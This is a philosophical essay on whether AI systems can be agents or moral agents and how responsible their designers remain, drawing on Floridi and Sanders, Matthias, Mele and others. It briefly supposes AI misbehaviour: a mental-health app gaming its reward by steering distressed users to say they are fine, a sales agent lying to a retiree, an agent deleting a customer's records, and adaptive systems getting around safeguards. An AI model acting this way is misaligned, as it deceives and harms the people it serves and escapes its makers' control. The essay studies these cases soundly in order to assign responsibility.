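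Still, the hierarchy and the causal test agree that an ordinary thermostat is not an agent, even though the hierarchy is based on a device's inner workings and the causal test on what the device would do if its actions had different effects. That agreement is some evidence that the verdict is more than a habit of speech. Both are more useful for ruling out agency than for establishing it, because Class III is easy to reach. It includes recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, and a single self-adjusting electrical component.

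### From agent to moral agent

Suppose a landlord installs a self-adjusting thermostat and sets it to keep a tenant's flat at 5 degrees in January. The thermostat may hold that temperature in ingenious ways as the tenant opens and closes the windows, but however well it adapts, it does not understand that freezing a tenant is wrong.

Realists about moral agency ask what else a system would need. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) considers four capacities a moral agent must have: acting intentionally, from beliefs, desires and intentions; having moral concepts such as wrongness; responding to moral reasons; and understanding why those reasons matter. Other philosophers add that it must be conscious or have goals of its own.

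Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like to be in pain or to see red. This differs from having information available for memory and reasoning, which Semler agrees a moral agent needs.

Kenneth Einar Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" because, in her view, they cannot be autonomous or respond to reasons without sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She thinks a moral agent has to feel moved by reasons, and that we are moved by imagining the pleasure or pain an action might cause. She does not require us to have felt every kind of pain, only to have some sense of what pain and pleasure are. On her view, the landlord could not make the thermostat in the freezing flat a moral agent by adding a camera and a detailed description of hypothermia, because the cold would still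 not matter to it.

Semler takes the capacities one at a time and argues that none of them requires feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport for a trip there, without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher can want a marker to write on the board without any sensation of wanting. Someone who had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, and that causing it is bad. To show that responding to reasons doesn't require feeling either, Semler describes a man choosing between two ways home, the shorter of which would injure a bystander. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against that route and change his plan. Feelings may help him, but he could do this by reasoning alone.

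Moral understanding is the hardest part of the dispute to settle. Semler points out that we understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like. Véliz can reply that we start from our own pain and extend it to the octopus, whereas a machine would have no pain to extend. Semler admits that nothing we know of has moral understanding without being conscious, so her claim is partly speculative. But she doubts that our own feelings contribute as much to moral understanding as Véliz supposes. Having been sad does not make someone understand depression, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it does.

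Semler then imagines a being that functions exactly like a human but feels nothing. It injures someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. Semler sees no clear reason not to hold it responsible. A critic will answer that the being gives the right explanation without understanding it. The example cannot settle this, because the dispute is about whether functioning correctly amounts to understanding.

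Semler's argument is stronger on acting wrongly than on deserving blame. If a being can recognise an injury as a reason not to do something and does it anyway, it is natural to say it acted wrongly, whether or not it felt anything. But some philosophers think blame is closely tied to emotions such as resentment and guilt, and Semler accepts that her argument will not persuade them. If blame is partly meant to make a wrongdoer feel how serious her act was, there is little point in blaming something that cannot feel.

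### Whose goals?

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reaches a more sceptical conclusion without relying on consciousness. She argues that AI systems may set their own sub-goals but that their overall goals come from people. Her main example is an app that monitors its users' mental health. It learns for itself which messages are warning signs and advises the user to seek help. But its designers chose the goal of getting people to seek help, and they decided that it should overestimate the risk of self-harm in doubtful cases.

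Popa allows that such a system has minimal agency in Barandiaran's sense, since it does something by itself according to a goal. Animals have this too, but nobody designed their goals of survival and reproduction. Adult humans have more agency because they pursue goals they set themselves. She denies that AI systems are moral agents and traces responsibility for what they do to the people who set their goals and the institutions that approve them.

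She uses this view to argue against Matthias's responsibility gap. She agrees that nobody can follow every step by which a learning machine reaches its output, but investigators can still ask what the machine was for and which other norms it should have respected. In one of his examples, a robot toy learns to race around a flat and injures a child. The toy was entertaining the child, as its designers intended, but safety matters more than entertainment, and the designers should have tested for this. If the mental-health app classifies someone as recovered too early, its designers have to answer for that, and perhaps so do the doctors who judged it suitable for the patient.

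The first problem with Popa's argument is that a goal can come from someone else and still be one's own, like many goals that people learn from their parents. Popa would need to show why a machine could never make a goal its own in the same way.

The other problem is that machines can learn goals that nobody gave them. Suppose the designers reward the app whenever users report feeling better. It might learn to steer distressed people into saying they are fine. It would be strange to call this a sub-goal of getting them to seek help, since it makes them less likely to do so. Popa's claim is true of the goals designers intend, but not always of the goals their systems learn. Her conclusion about responsibility still holds here, because the designers chose the reward and could have tested what the app learned from it.

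### What designers owe if agency is a fact

If agency is a fact about a system, a company's advertising and legal arguments cannot determine whether the system is an agent. The company may sincerely believe it is selling a tool when it is selling an agent. This mistake could be dangerous, because a system that adapts in pursuit of a goal may get around a safeguard that would stop a fixed mechanism. The company is also better placed than its customers to find out which it is selling, since it controls the training and can experiment before anyone else is at risk. It therefore has a duty to investigate before release, and if it chooses not to, its ignorance does not excuse it.

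Engineers can start with the causal test by changing what a system's actions do and checking whether its behaviour adapts, both in the finished product and after retraining. Kenton and colleagues show why this is useful with the example of a content recommendation system. To keep such a system from pushing users towards extreme views, earlier researchers had proposed that it aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than actual clicks. They judged this safe because the system seemed to have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But engineers commonly build the user model from past clicks, so if people begin to react differently to recommendations, the model will change, and so will the recommendations. Because the system adapts to its own influence on people, Kenton and colleagues conclude that it can be said to influence them in a goal-directed way. The original diagram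 of the system did not show how the engineers had built the user model, so nobody could have found the problem from the diagram alone.

Designers should also say what they do not know. A company that reports that its thermostat is not an agent should state where it drew the system's boundary, which changes it tried and which it could not test. If a server retrains the thermostat every night, customers learn little from a finding about the wall unit alone. Kagan and colleagues describe a lack of reliable ways to identify conscious agency in unusual cases such as AI, so a company that confidently denied its thermostat was conscious would be claiming more than anyone knows.

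A company will often have to act before it knows whether its system is an agent. If it treats a tool as an agent, it may waste money on safeguards, and users may trust the machine's judgement or blame it for what its makers did. If it treats an agent as a tool, it may fail to watch for ways the system could get around safeguards. If the agent is also conscious, people may wrong it without realising.

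Let p be the probability that the system is an agent, L the cost of failing to take some precaution if it is one, and M the cost of taking that precaution if it is not. The precaution is worth taking when

pL > (1 − p)M.

If L is nine times M, this holds whenever p is above 10 per cent. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the inequality shows why a company need not be convinced that it has built an agent before it takes precautions. It also shows that the company need not base every decision on a single verdict about whether the system is an agent. The company can keep a detailed log of what the system does, because this costs little if the system turns out to be a tool, but refuse to let the system take the blame for an accident, because victims could then lose their compensation.

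### Would an agent in the machine excuse its maker?

A company is not excused for the harm its product does just because the product is an agent, though some companies might claim to be. Suppose two heating systems for a nursery have the same small chance of dangerously overheating the room over a winter. One has a sensor that sometimes sticks. The other has learned to keep rooms warm and adapts when conditions change, but it sometimes overcompensates when someone opens a window. Both makers know of the risk and could remove it at the same cost. Only the learning system is an agent by the causal test, but selling it is no less wrong than selling the one with the bad sensor.

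In practice, the makers' knowledge and control would rarely be equal. An agent may be harder to predict because it finds unexpected ways to reach its goal, and its maker may deserve less blame for a harm that no reasonable testing would have revealed. But an undetectable fault in a sensor would excuse the maker just as much, because the excuse is the maker's unavoidable ignorance and doesn't depend on the product being an agent. A company that knows its product will find unexpected methods also has more reason to test it and to monitor it after release. If it skips the tests, we can blame it for releasing the product even when it could not have foreseen the particular accident.

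A machine that was a full moral agent might itself deserve blame. This need not reduce its maker's blame, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided. If two burglars plan a robbery together, each can be fully to blame for it.

The best case for excusing designers compares them to employers. If a careful employer hires a nanny with excellent references and she unexpectedly steals from the family, we blame her and not the employer. But a designer decides much of what a machine will be disposed to do, whereas the employer did not shape the nanny's character. The maker of a moral agent could therefore use the employer's excuse only for conduct that it had no reason to expect, given its design choices and proper testing. It would also have to show that its product was a moral agent, and even Semler, who thinks such machines are possible, believes that building one is a long way off.

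## A program that changes its own rules: does its designer stay responsible?

Many programs already count as moral agents by a less demanding standard than Semler's. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued that a program can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. One of their conditions is that it can change its own rules. Designers might cite this ability as an excuse, because a program that rewrites its rules may do things nobody programmed it to do.

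### Levels of abstraction

A level of abstraction is the set of features an observer chooses to consider when describing a system. Someone buying a used car may record how many owners it has had and whether it has an alarm. A mechanic records the state of the engine and bodywork, and an insurer records the running costs and market value. All three describe the same car correctly. Floridi and Sanders hold that we cannot say whether something is an agent until we specify which features we are considering.

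Some levels leave out too much. An observer who records only whether a thing affects its surroundings cannot tell a person from an earthquake. Floridi and Sanders therefore propose three criteria for an agent. It responds to a stimulus by changing its state (interactivity), can also change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability).

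They illustrate the criteria with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position in the game and contains coloured beads for the legal moves. To make a move, the operator finds the right box and picks a bead at random. If Menace loses, the operator removes one bead for each move it made. If the game is a draw, he adds one, and if Menace wins, he adds three. Suppose a box contains two beads for the centre square and two for a corner, and Menace plays the centre. If it loses the game, its chance of playing the centre next time falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If it wins, the chance rises to 5/7. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

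Whether Menace is an agent depends on how much an observer can see. In a single game, she sees it respond to its opponent with moves the opponent did not dictate, but she cannot see it learn. Over a long tournament, she sees its play improve, so it meets all three criteria. If she can also look inside the boxes, she finds that it always followed the same rule, which was to draw a bead at random and adjust the beads after each game. Adjusting the beads changes only the machine's state, so at this level Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

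Floridi and Sanders think the tournament level suits most modern software because users cannot read the code. This has the odd consequence that a company could make its program an agent by keeping the code secret and end its agency by publishing the code. But they allow that some levels suit a purpose better than others, and a level for deciding what a company owes should include what its own engineers can see.

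### Accountable but not responsible

For Floridi and Sanders, a moral agent is any agent that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two hospital carers, one a human and one a machine. Each monitors patients, makes decisions and revises its methods when treatments fail. One kills a patient and the other cures her. Floridi and Sanders argue that if we cannot tell from this description which is the human, we should count both as moral agents.

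A critic will reply that the description leaves out what makes the human responsible. Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to blame the machine. But they distinguish responsibility, which requires the relevant intentions, from accountability, which only requires being the source of good or evil. Oedipus did everything he could to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, but did both anyway. On their view, he was accountable for these evils but not responsible, and the same can be true of a machine.

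The Oedipus example is not enough to support the argument. Oedipus was the kind of being that can deserve blame, and he had an excuse, whereas a machine that cannot deserve blame for anything does not need one. The search-and-rescue dog is a better comparison, but someone who already denies that dogs are moral agents will say the same of the machine.

To judge such an agent, Floridi and Sanders propose a threshold. An observer calculates a score, f, from the features she is observing and sets a tolerance, T. The agent is morally good as long as

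f ≤ T

at all times, and evil if the score ever exceeds the tolerance. For an email filter that learns its user's preferences, the score could be the percentage of messages it puts in the wrong place. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, a filter that misplaces 8 messages in 1,000 is good, and one that misplaces 12 is evil.

"Evil" is too strong a word for an email filter, but a more serious problem is that this score counts every message equally, so a "good" filter might have hidden the result of a cancer test. A better score would give that message more weight, but then someone has to choose the weights as well as the tolerance. Floridi and Sanders accept that people set the tolerance by making ethical judgements, so the verdict on the filter depends on a human decision that we can also criticise. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter in a book on Floridi's philosophy, criticises the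 attempt to use levels and thresholds to turn systems into moral agents.

Floridi and Sanders want us to be able to correct a machine without first finding a human to blame, but they still hold that people who make artificial agents are responsible for what they create. This leaves open how far a designer's responsibility extends once her program has rewritten itself.

### A table with three rows

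In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) ask whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They describe the program as a table that controls its behaviour. A user sees only the behaviour, while the designer also sees the table.

A very simple email filter might have this table:

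| Incoming message | What the filter does |
|---|---|
| From a saved contact | Delivers it |
| From a stranger, without a link | Delivers it |
| From a stranger, with a link | Sends it to junk |

Suppose the filter cannot change the table. A user may be puzzled that some strangers get through and others do not, but the engineer wrote every row and can predict what will happen to any message. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They think the designer's view also reveals a difference between the program and a human being, for whom nobody wrote a table.

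Now suppose the engineer adds an instruction. If the user deletes three messages of the same kind in a row without opening them, the filter will send that kind to junk from then on. The user deletes three sales pitches from strangers, and the filter rewrites the second row:

| Incoming message | What the filter does |
|---|---|
| From a saved contact | Delivers it |
| From a stranger, without a link | Sends it to junk |
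| From a stranger, with a link | Sends it to junk |

The next message from a stranger is from a hospital that has moved her operation to Friday. She never sees it and misses the operation.

The filter produced the row that hid the message by following an instruction the engineer wrote, and she could easily have foreseen the result. At her level, the filter's rule is as constant as Menace's, because she could print it as a longer, fixed table with the number of unopened messages as an extra input.

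She could even have checked every table the filter might end up with, because three rows with two possible outputs each give only 2³ = 8 tables. Forty rows would give 2⁴⁰, or more than a trillion, too many for her to read. But she could still lock the first row, so that messages from saved contacts always arrive, and make the filter send the user a weekly list of what it has put in junk. She would know that both safeguards hold in every version, although she could not predict which version a particular user would have.

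The hardest case for Grodzinsky and colleagues is a fully modifiable table. A filter with such a table could add rows, unlock the first row, or replace the instruction that determines when it makes changes. They suppose that the program is also capable of learning and intention, or at least their machine equivalents, and that it meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. They hold that even then the designer retains "strong moral responsibility".

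The best argument for this conclusion is that the engineer decided to make the whole table modifiable. She also chose the original rows, the original instruction for changing them and the behaviour that the filter would learn from. It would be strange if her own decision to make everything modifiable freed her from responsibility.

"Strong" is still weaker than "full", for good reason. After two years of use, the user's habits, or spammers who learned to manipulate the table, may have shaped it more than anything the engineer wrote. She may have had no way to know that it would contain a particular row. It makes sense to hold her responsible for releasing the filter without locks and for the kinds of harm she should have expected, such as lost messages, but it makes less sense to blame her equally for everything the filter ever does.

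### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, thinks that designers of learning machines often cannot justly be held responsible at all. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives.
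2. Some machines change the rules they act on while they are operating, in response to their surroundings.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator of such a machine can adequately predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
4. So it is unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does there.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
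6. So there will be more and more harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

Premise 1 explains how we assign responsibility for ordinary machines. According to Matthias, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator by telling her in the operating manual what the machine will do. Candles have no manual, but everyone knows roughly what they do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a NASA technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay.

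To support premises 2 and 3, Matthias imagines that the Mars vehicle learns from its own video images which ground is easy to cross. If it drives into a hole, the operator can say that she didn't command it to. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gained on Mars.

Matthias's other main example is a group of lifts in an office tower that learn where people are likely to be waiting. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lifts have to keep learning, because a week-long conference on one floor can change the traffic in the whole building. They learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias thinks this is new, because people normally assume that a machine's errors are mistakes by whoever made it.

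He describes programmers losing control in stages. A programmer who writes every instruction can find any error and correct it. If she trains a neural network, she cannot read what it has learned from the large set of numerical weights that store it, so she has to test the network instead. If the network keeps learning while in use, her test results go out of date. If she uses simulated evolution to produce a program, she does not write the final code.

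### Releasing an unpredictable machine

The weakest part of the argument is the step from premise 3 to the conclusion in 4. The lifts' manufacturer cannot predict what they will do on a particular Tuesday, but it may know a good deal about what they will do in a year. Suppose that they make 10,000 trips a day and that one trip in a million leaves someone waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer should then expect

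10,000 × 365 ÷ 1,000,000 = 3.65

such incidents a year. It does not know who will be left waiting, but a drunk driver does not know whom he will hit either. The manufacturer could also add a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited for five minutes, whatever the network has learned.

In a footnote, Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without any guarantee of the outcome. In another footnote, he concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if the manual did not properly describe their dangers, but calls this "a different point". Selling a dangerous lift is different from leaving an executive on the 34th floor, because two manufacturers could be equally careless and only one might have the bad luck to cause harm. But if we can blame a manufacturer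 for selling the lifts, and the risk of that very harm is what made selling them careless, the responsibility gap is much smaller than Matthias suggests.

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, gives a more general version of this reply. She argues that people can decide to use machines they cannot fully understand or control without having to accept that nobody will answer for what the machines do. If a responsibility gap ever arises, it will be because people chose to have one. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) adds that engineers will still understand at some level how a learning program works, even when they cannot predict each of its actions. Someone has to decide whether the program is reliable enough for its task, and we can ask whether that decision was reasonable.

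Johnson also rejects the assumption behind premise 5 that we are bound to end up with uncontrollable machines. She points out that funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all affect which technologies get built. In 2012, for example, a US Department of Defense report suggested that military robot development would focus less on autonomy and more on supporting human decisions. Matthias's premise is plausible for a Mars vehicle, which nobody on Earth can steer in time, but less so for lifts, since office workers could put up with slower ones.

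The philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts that nobody could be responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does, and concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons. But this suggests that we could blame a commander for using one anyway.

Others reject premise 1, that responsibility requires control. As Johnson reports, Matteo Santoro and colleagues point out that we already hold people responsible for some things they could not control. Johnson's example is strict liability, a legal rule under which someone has to pay for a harm even if she was not at fault. This shows that victims can be compensated, but not that anyone deserves blame. Michael Nagenborg and colleagues argue instead that responsibility for risky products is part of an engineer's profession. This answers the moral problem better because it explains why an engineer should have to answer for the lifts, though she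 might answer for them without being to blame.

### Keeping computers tethered to people

Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, object to how Floridi and Sanders separate a program from its makers. They argue that when we discuss responsibility, we should describe computer systems as connected to the people who create and use them. If we look only at the filter's behaviour, we leave out the engineer, so the filter seems to be the source of the harm.

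Johnson had already argued in *Computer systems* (2006) that computers meet four of the five traditional conditions for moral agency but cannot meet the other, because they do not have "intendings to act", which she thinks arise from an agent's freedom. She still thinks computer systems fall within the scope of morality because, unlike rocks, they have a kind of intentionality.

A supporter of Floridi and Sanders could reply that tethering assumes what Johnson and Miller need to prove. If a program were a moral agent, always mentioning its makers might stop us from noticing. A realist about agency should accept this reply, because how we describe a program doesn't determine what it is. But tethering is still a good policy for deciding who has to answer for a harm. An employee is an agent, and when she injures a customer at work, we still ask what her employer told her to do.

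The disagreement is partly about what "accountable" means. Johnson uses a definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which someone is accountable if she has to explain and justify her conduct to others, who can question her and may impose consequences. The email filter is accountable for hiding the hospital's message in Floridi and Sanders's sense, but in Bovens's sense the company is accountable and the filter is not, because only the company can explain to the patient why the filter was allowed to do this and make amends.

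If a machine is tethered to people, we still have to decide which of them should answer for it. Technology and Society considers a robot that navigates a hospital on its own to deliver remote care. Its engineers have to make sure it is safe and adequately tested. The hospital has to train its operators, and the buyer has to check that it will not disrupt other hospital procedures. The magazine recommends settling such questions early, because the design may limit the choices later. For instance, if engineers build a recorder into a vehicle, investigators can use it to work out who was at fault in an accident.

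### Language models and agents

Matthias was writing about machines that learn while they work. A company usually trains a language model and then releases it with its weights fixed. At the designer's level, the model is therefore more like the table that never changes than like the lifts, although the table would be too large to print and the model's output is often partly random. Premise 2 is false of such a model on its own. Premise 3 may still be true, because nobody can try every prompt. But the company can run exactly the same model thousands of times before release, and using the model will not make those results out of date, whereas using the lifts would.

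Premise 2 becomes more plausible when a company turns a language model into an agent that can save notes for itself or edit its own instructions. The agent's behavior in March may then depend on what it wrote in January, even though the model's weights have not changed. The company still decides what the agent is allowed to rewrite, much as the engineer decides which rows to lock. If another firm gives the agent new tools and instructions, that firm makes some of these decisions too.

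*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, argues that using autonomous AI does not necessarily lead to a responsibility gap. This challenges Matthias's inference that a loss of control means a lack of responsibility. The chapter is about autonomous systems in general, but the point applies to a company that lets an agent edit its own instructions without testing the effects. Such a company can know that it has not run the tests even though it cannot predict each edit.

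The chapter also argues that even if Matthias's premises are true, a responsibility gap would not necessarily be a problem. Matthias accepts that when a Mars vehicle is lost through nobody's fault, society should bear the cost without looking for a culprit. We could say the same when a company has properly tested an agent that then causes a harm no reasonable test would have revealed. But losing the vehicle injures nobody, whereas an agent may harm people who never agreed to take the risk.

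Even if nobody is to blame, those people may have other claims on the company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into several problems, only one of which is about blame. Others concern whether anyone can explain what happened and whether designers recognise their duty to prevent future harm. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records because of a note it wrote to itself months earlier, and no reasonable test would have revealed the danger. The company may not deserve blame, but it still owes her an explanation and has to find out whether its other agents have written similar notes.

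## A person made to order: can a designed agent be responsible?

Even a machine with every capacity of a moral agent might have an excuse that ordinary people lack, because somebody else chose what it wants. The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a human case that raises the same problem, and *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) discusses it at length. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, and she knows enough about both to predict it. She assembles a zygote atom by atom in a woman called Mary, and it grows into Ernie, a man with ideal self-control. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, judges that an act is best and performs it, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

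Mele doesn't specify the act, so suppose Ernie poisons his aunt for her money. Nobody threatens him, and he has no irresistible urge to kill. He acts on his own reasons, but Diana built him to have those reasons.

### Ernie and Diana

Diana is plainly responsible. She knew the aunt would die and she arranged it, so she had more knowledge and control than any human murderer could have. It doesn't excuse her that the plan took thirty years or depended on someone else's decision.

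Ernie is a harder case. Philosophers use examples like his to argue that nobody can be responsible in a deterministic universe:

1. Ernie is not responsible for the poisoning, because of how Diana made him.
2. In a deterministic universe, the way Ernie's zygote came to exist does not differ from the way anyone else's did in any respect that matters to responsibility.
3. So in a deterministic universe, nobody is responsible for anything.

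This is a version of the manipulation argument. Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, have to reject one of the premises. Mele expects them to reject the first and say that Ernie is responsible.

Derk Pereboom's version replaces the goddess with a team of neuroscientists. They program a man called Plum at the start of his life so that he often reasons selfishly, and as a result he later kills someone. Plum can usually restrain himself for moral reasons, but in these circumstances he does not. Pereboom thinks Plum is not responsible, whether the programming happened seconds or forty years before the killing.

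If Diana planned only the poisoning, Ernie might still be responsible for everything else he does. Mele also describes a Diana who plans everything Ernie will ever do. Engineers resemble this second Diana in that they make the whole system, but they can foresee far less of what it will do.

### Robots as manipulated people

People who deny that robots can be responsible usually name a capacity that robots lack, and roboticists reply that they will add it. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) grants robots all such capacities, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values, but argues that a robot might still not be responsible because of how it acquired them.

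In one of Mele's cases, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth, after careful thought, prefers a broader life. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous, or governs herself, and that Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

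A new robot differs from Beth because it has no earlier values for anyone to erase. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore use Mele's idea of a compelled attitude, roughly a value or desire that an agent cannot get rid of and did not arrange to have. Mele imagines a devil who creates a person with such values. The values are compelled even though the devil overrides nobody's judgement. Hakli and Mäkelä say the same of a robot's reward function, the formula that scores outcomes while the robot learns. The robot needs some such goal to start learning, so everything it learns depends on a goal that other people gave it.

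Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, contrast this with the son of a tyrannical soldier, who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing he starts to doubt what he is doing, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They question whether we can even imagine a robot doing this. Determinism is not their objection to robots. They say an agent in a deterministic universe can be autonomous if its choices come from goals and values that are authentically its own.

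But people also have desires that they did not choose and cannot lose, such as thirst or a taste for sugar. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that an attitude can be compelled even if no agent put it there, so evolution can compel attitudes too. The soldier's son used some of his values, perhaps sympathy, to criticise the others, without stepping outside all of them. If that is enough for him, it should be enough for a robot that can reject most of its values with the help of a few fixed ones. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument works best against a robot with one permanent goal that governs everything else. A reward function also may not always be one of the robot's own values, because engineers may use it only in training, and the finished system may pursue something else.

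Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, separates limits on what someone can choose from control over how he chooses. Suppose a schemer will step in if a man seems about to do anything other than hurt his neighbour. If the man spreads lies about the neighbour because he wants to, he is responsible, even though his only alternatives were other ways of hurting the neighbour. Now suppose the schemer secretly changes the man's beliefs and desires so that the man cannot conceive of doing anything else. Courtenage thinks this excuses the man, although he is still doing what he wants. He argues that designers do the same to a machine when they fix the beliefs and desires behind its choices, so the machine is permanently excused. Rewriting its own code would not make it responsible, because it would judge each change by standards that came from the original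 design.

This argument seems to imply that companies are not responsible either, since their founders also design them for a purpose. Courtenage wants to keep the common view that companies can be responsible. He replies that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, and that a company's members have wills that its founders did not design. A board can adopt environmental goals, for instance, because its members care about the environment.

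The exception for companies makes it harder to exclude every machine. A language model learns from text by millions of people and may pick up values that nobody who built it selected. Courtenage can answer that a company is made up of people and a model is not. But if companies are exempt because they are partly free from their design, it is not obvious why that freedom has to come from members. He allows that a sufficiently general design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible, but he does not say how general it would have to be. His example is a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how.

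### What a responsible machine would need

In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, but that such agents would be much harder to build on some theories than on others. The theories differ over what, if anything, is wrong with Ernie's history. Gudmunsen's earlier thesis explains the main replies, from which we can work out what a machine would need beyond the usual capacities of a moral agent.

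Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson think that only the agent's present character matters. For Frankfurt, people are responsible for what they do if they identify with the desires that move them. Ernie does, so he is responsible, whatever Diana did. A machine would need the right relation between its desires and its considered values, but how engineers produced it would not matter. This reply places fewer conditions on the machine's history than any other. It also implies that Beth is responsible for what she does after the brainwashing, which many people find hard to believe.

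John Martin Fischer agrees that Ernie is responsible but not that Beth is. The brainwashers overrode values Beth already had, whereas Ernie had no earlier values for Diana to override, so his way of reasoning is his own. On this view, a machine could be responsible if a company chose its first values, but not if the company secretly replaced them later. This would be a considerable constraint in practice, because companies often retrain their systems. Oddly, an artificial sales agent whose scruples were removed in an update would have Beth's excuse, but an identical agent built without scruples would not.

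Robyn Repko Waller holds that someone deserves less blame for an act if another agent intended him to do it and intervened to bring it about. On this view, Ernie has some excuse for the poisoning, but not for a lie he told at school that Diana never planned. A machine would be excused only for acts its makers intended, and makers seldom intend the harm their products do, so this excuse would rarely apply. Fischer objects that Diana might have assembled the same zygote by accident. Ernie would then be the same man, and it is hard to see why her intentions should affect his responsibility.

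Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look instead for an act's causal source, the cause most reliably connected with it across different circumstances. If you decide to go home, you will usually get there despite rain or a late bus, and if you decide to stay, you will not go. Nothing else normally predicts your journey as well as your own decision. But Diana's plan predicts the poisoning at least as reliably as Ernie's decision does, because she would have built a different man if she had wanted the aunt to live. Parents have no such control, because the genes their child inherits are a matter of chance and their decision to have a child does not reliably lead to any particular act thirty years later.

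This explains why Ernie seems to have an excuse that other people lack, but it needs revising. Hannah Tierney and David Glick describe a distracted driver who crashes at a pothole. The pothole might be the causal source of the crash, yet the driver is still to blame. Gudmunsen therefore proposes that only another agent's action can take away someone's responsibility in this way. On this view, if an electrical field gave Beth the values of Ann, her history would excuse her if someone had arranged the field, but not if it was a freak event. Gudmunsen accepts this result, but Mele thinks Beth loses her autonomy in both cases.

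The thesis concludes that no existing artificial system satisfies Gudmunsen's rule, because the makers' choices are still the most reliable cause of most of what each system does. Picking a machine's desires at random from a list would not help, since the makers wrote the list, and a machine with entirely random desires would probably not be a coherent agent. Gudmunsen's most promising candidate is a machine that evolves in an artificial environment without its designers steering the result. But customers buy machines to do particular jobs, and a company with so little influence over what its machine did would find it hard to promise that the machine was useful or safe.

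Incompatibilists who believe in free will also require that the past not settle what the machine chooses. A random number generator would not be enough, because, as Courtenage points out, the designers would have decided to include it and to make the machine follow its results.

### Is there only so much blame to go round?

Diana's actions are the same whichever of these replies about Ernie is right. A company might still hope that its product's responsibility would reduce its own. Suppose an insurer pays to use an artificial sales agent that meets all the conditions for responsibility. The agent tells a retired man that his old policy has lapsed. He believes it, buys a new one and loses 8,000 dollars.

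Compensation is a fixed sum, so if the insurer pays the man 5,000 of the 8,000 dollars he is due, the company that made the agent can owe him at most the other 3,000. But one person's blame does not reduce another's, as the two burglars who planned a robbery together show. If blame were divided like compensation, a murderer with ninety-nine accomplices would bear only a hundredth of it. A woman who hires a killer likewise cannot defend herself by saying that he was a responsible adult who could have refused.

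Accomplices need not be equally to blame. A getaway driver who thought he was helping with a burglary is less to blame for a shooting than the gunman is, because he knew less, not because the gunman's blame reduces his. Similarly, facts about the sales agent can reduce its maker's blame only if they show something about the maker's own conduct, for example that the maker could not have foreseen the lie.

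Deery and Nahmias say that two agents may share responsibility when each is an equally reliable cause of an act. One cause may explain an act better than another, but someone who is not the main cause can still be fully to blame for recklessly making the act possible. Even if blame were divided, Hakli and Mäkelä would give none of it to the machine, because they reject the suggestion that a robot could be partly responsible as a member of a team with humans.

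### A maker who chose the values and sells the work

The comparison with accomplices fails in two ways. First, the hired killer had his own values, and might have been horrified and called the police. The company largely shaped how its sales agent would respond to a chance to lie, so it cannot say it relied on the agent's independent conscience. In that respect its position is worse than an accomplice's. Second, accomplices usually want the crime to happen, whereas the company may only have been careless when it rewarded the agent for closing sales.

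Parents shape their children's values too, but part of their excuse for what their grown children do is that they no longer control them. Children meet other people, reject some of what they learned at home, and eventually have a right to run their own lives. A company that provides its agent as a service can still test, retrain or switch off the agent, so it cannot use the parents' excuse if it keeps that control in order to sell the agent's work. If the company thinks the agent is entitled to an adult's independence, it has to explain why it is selling that work.

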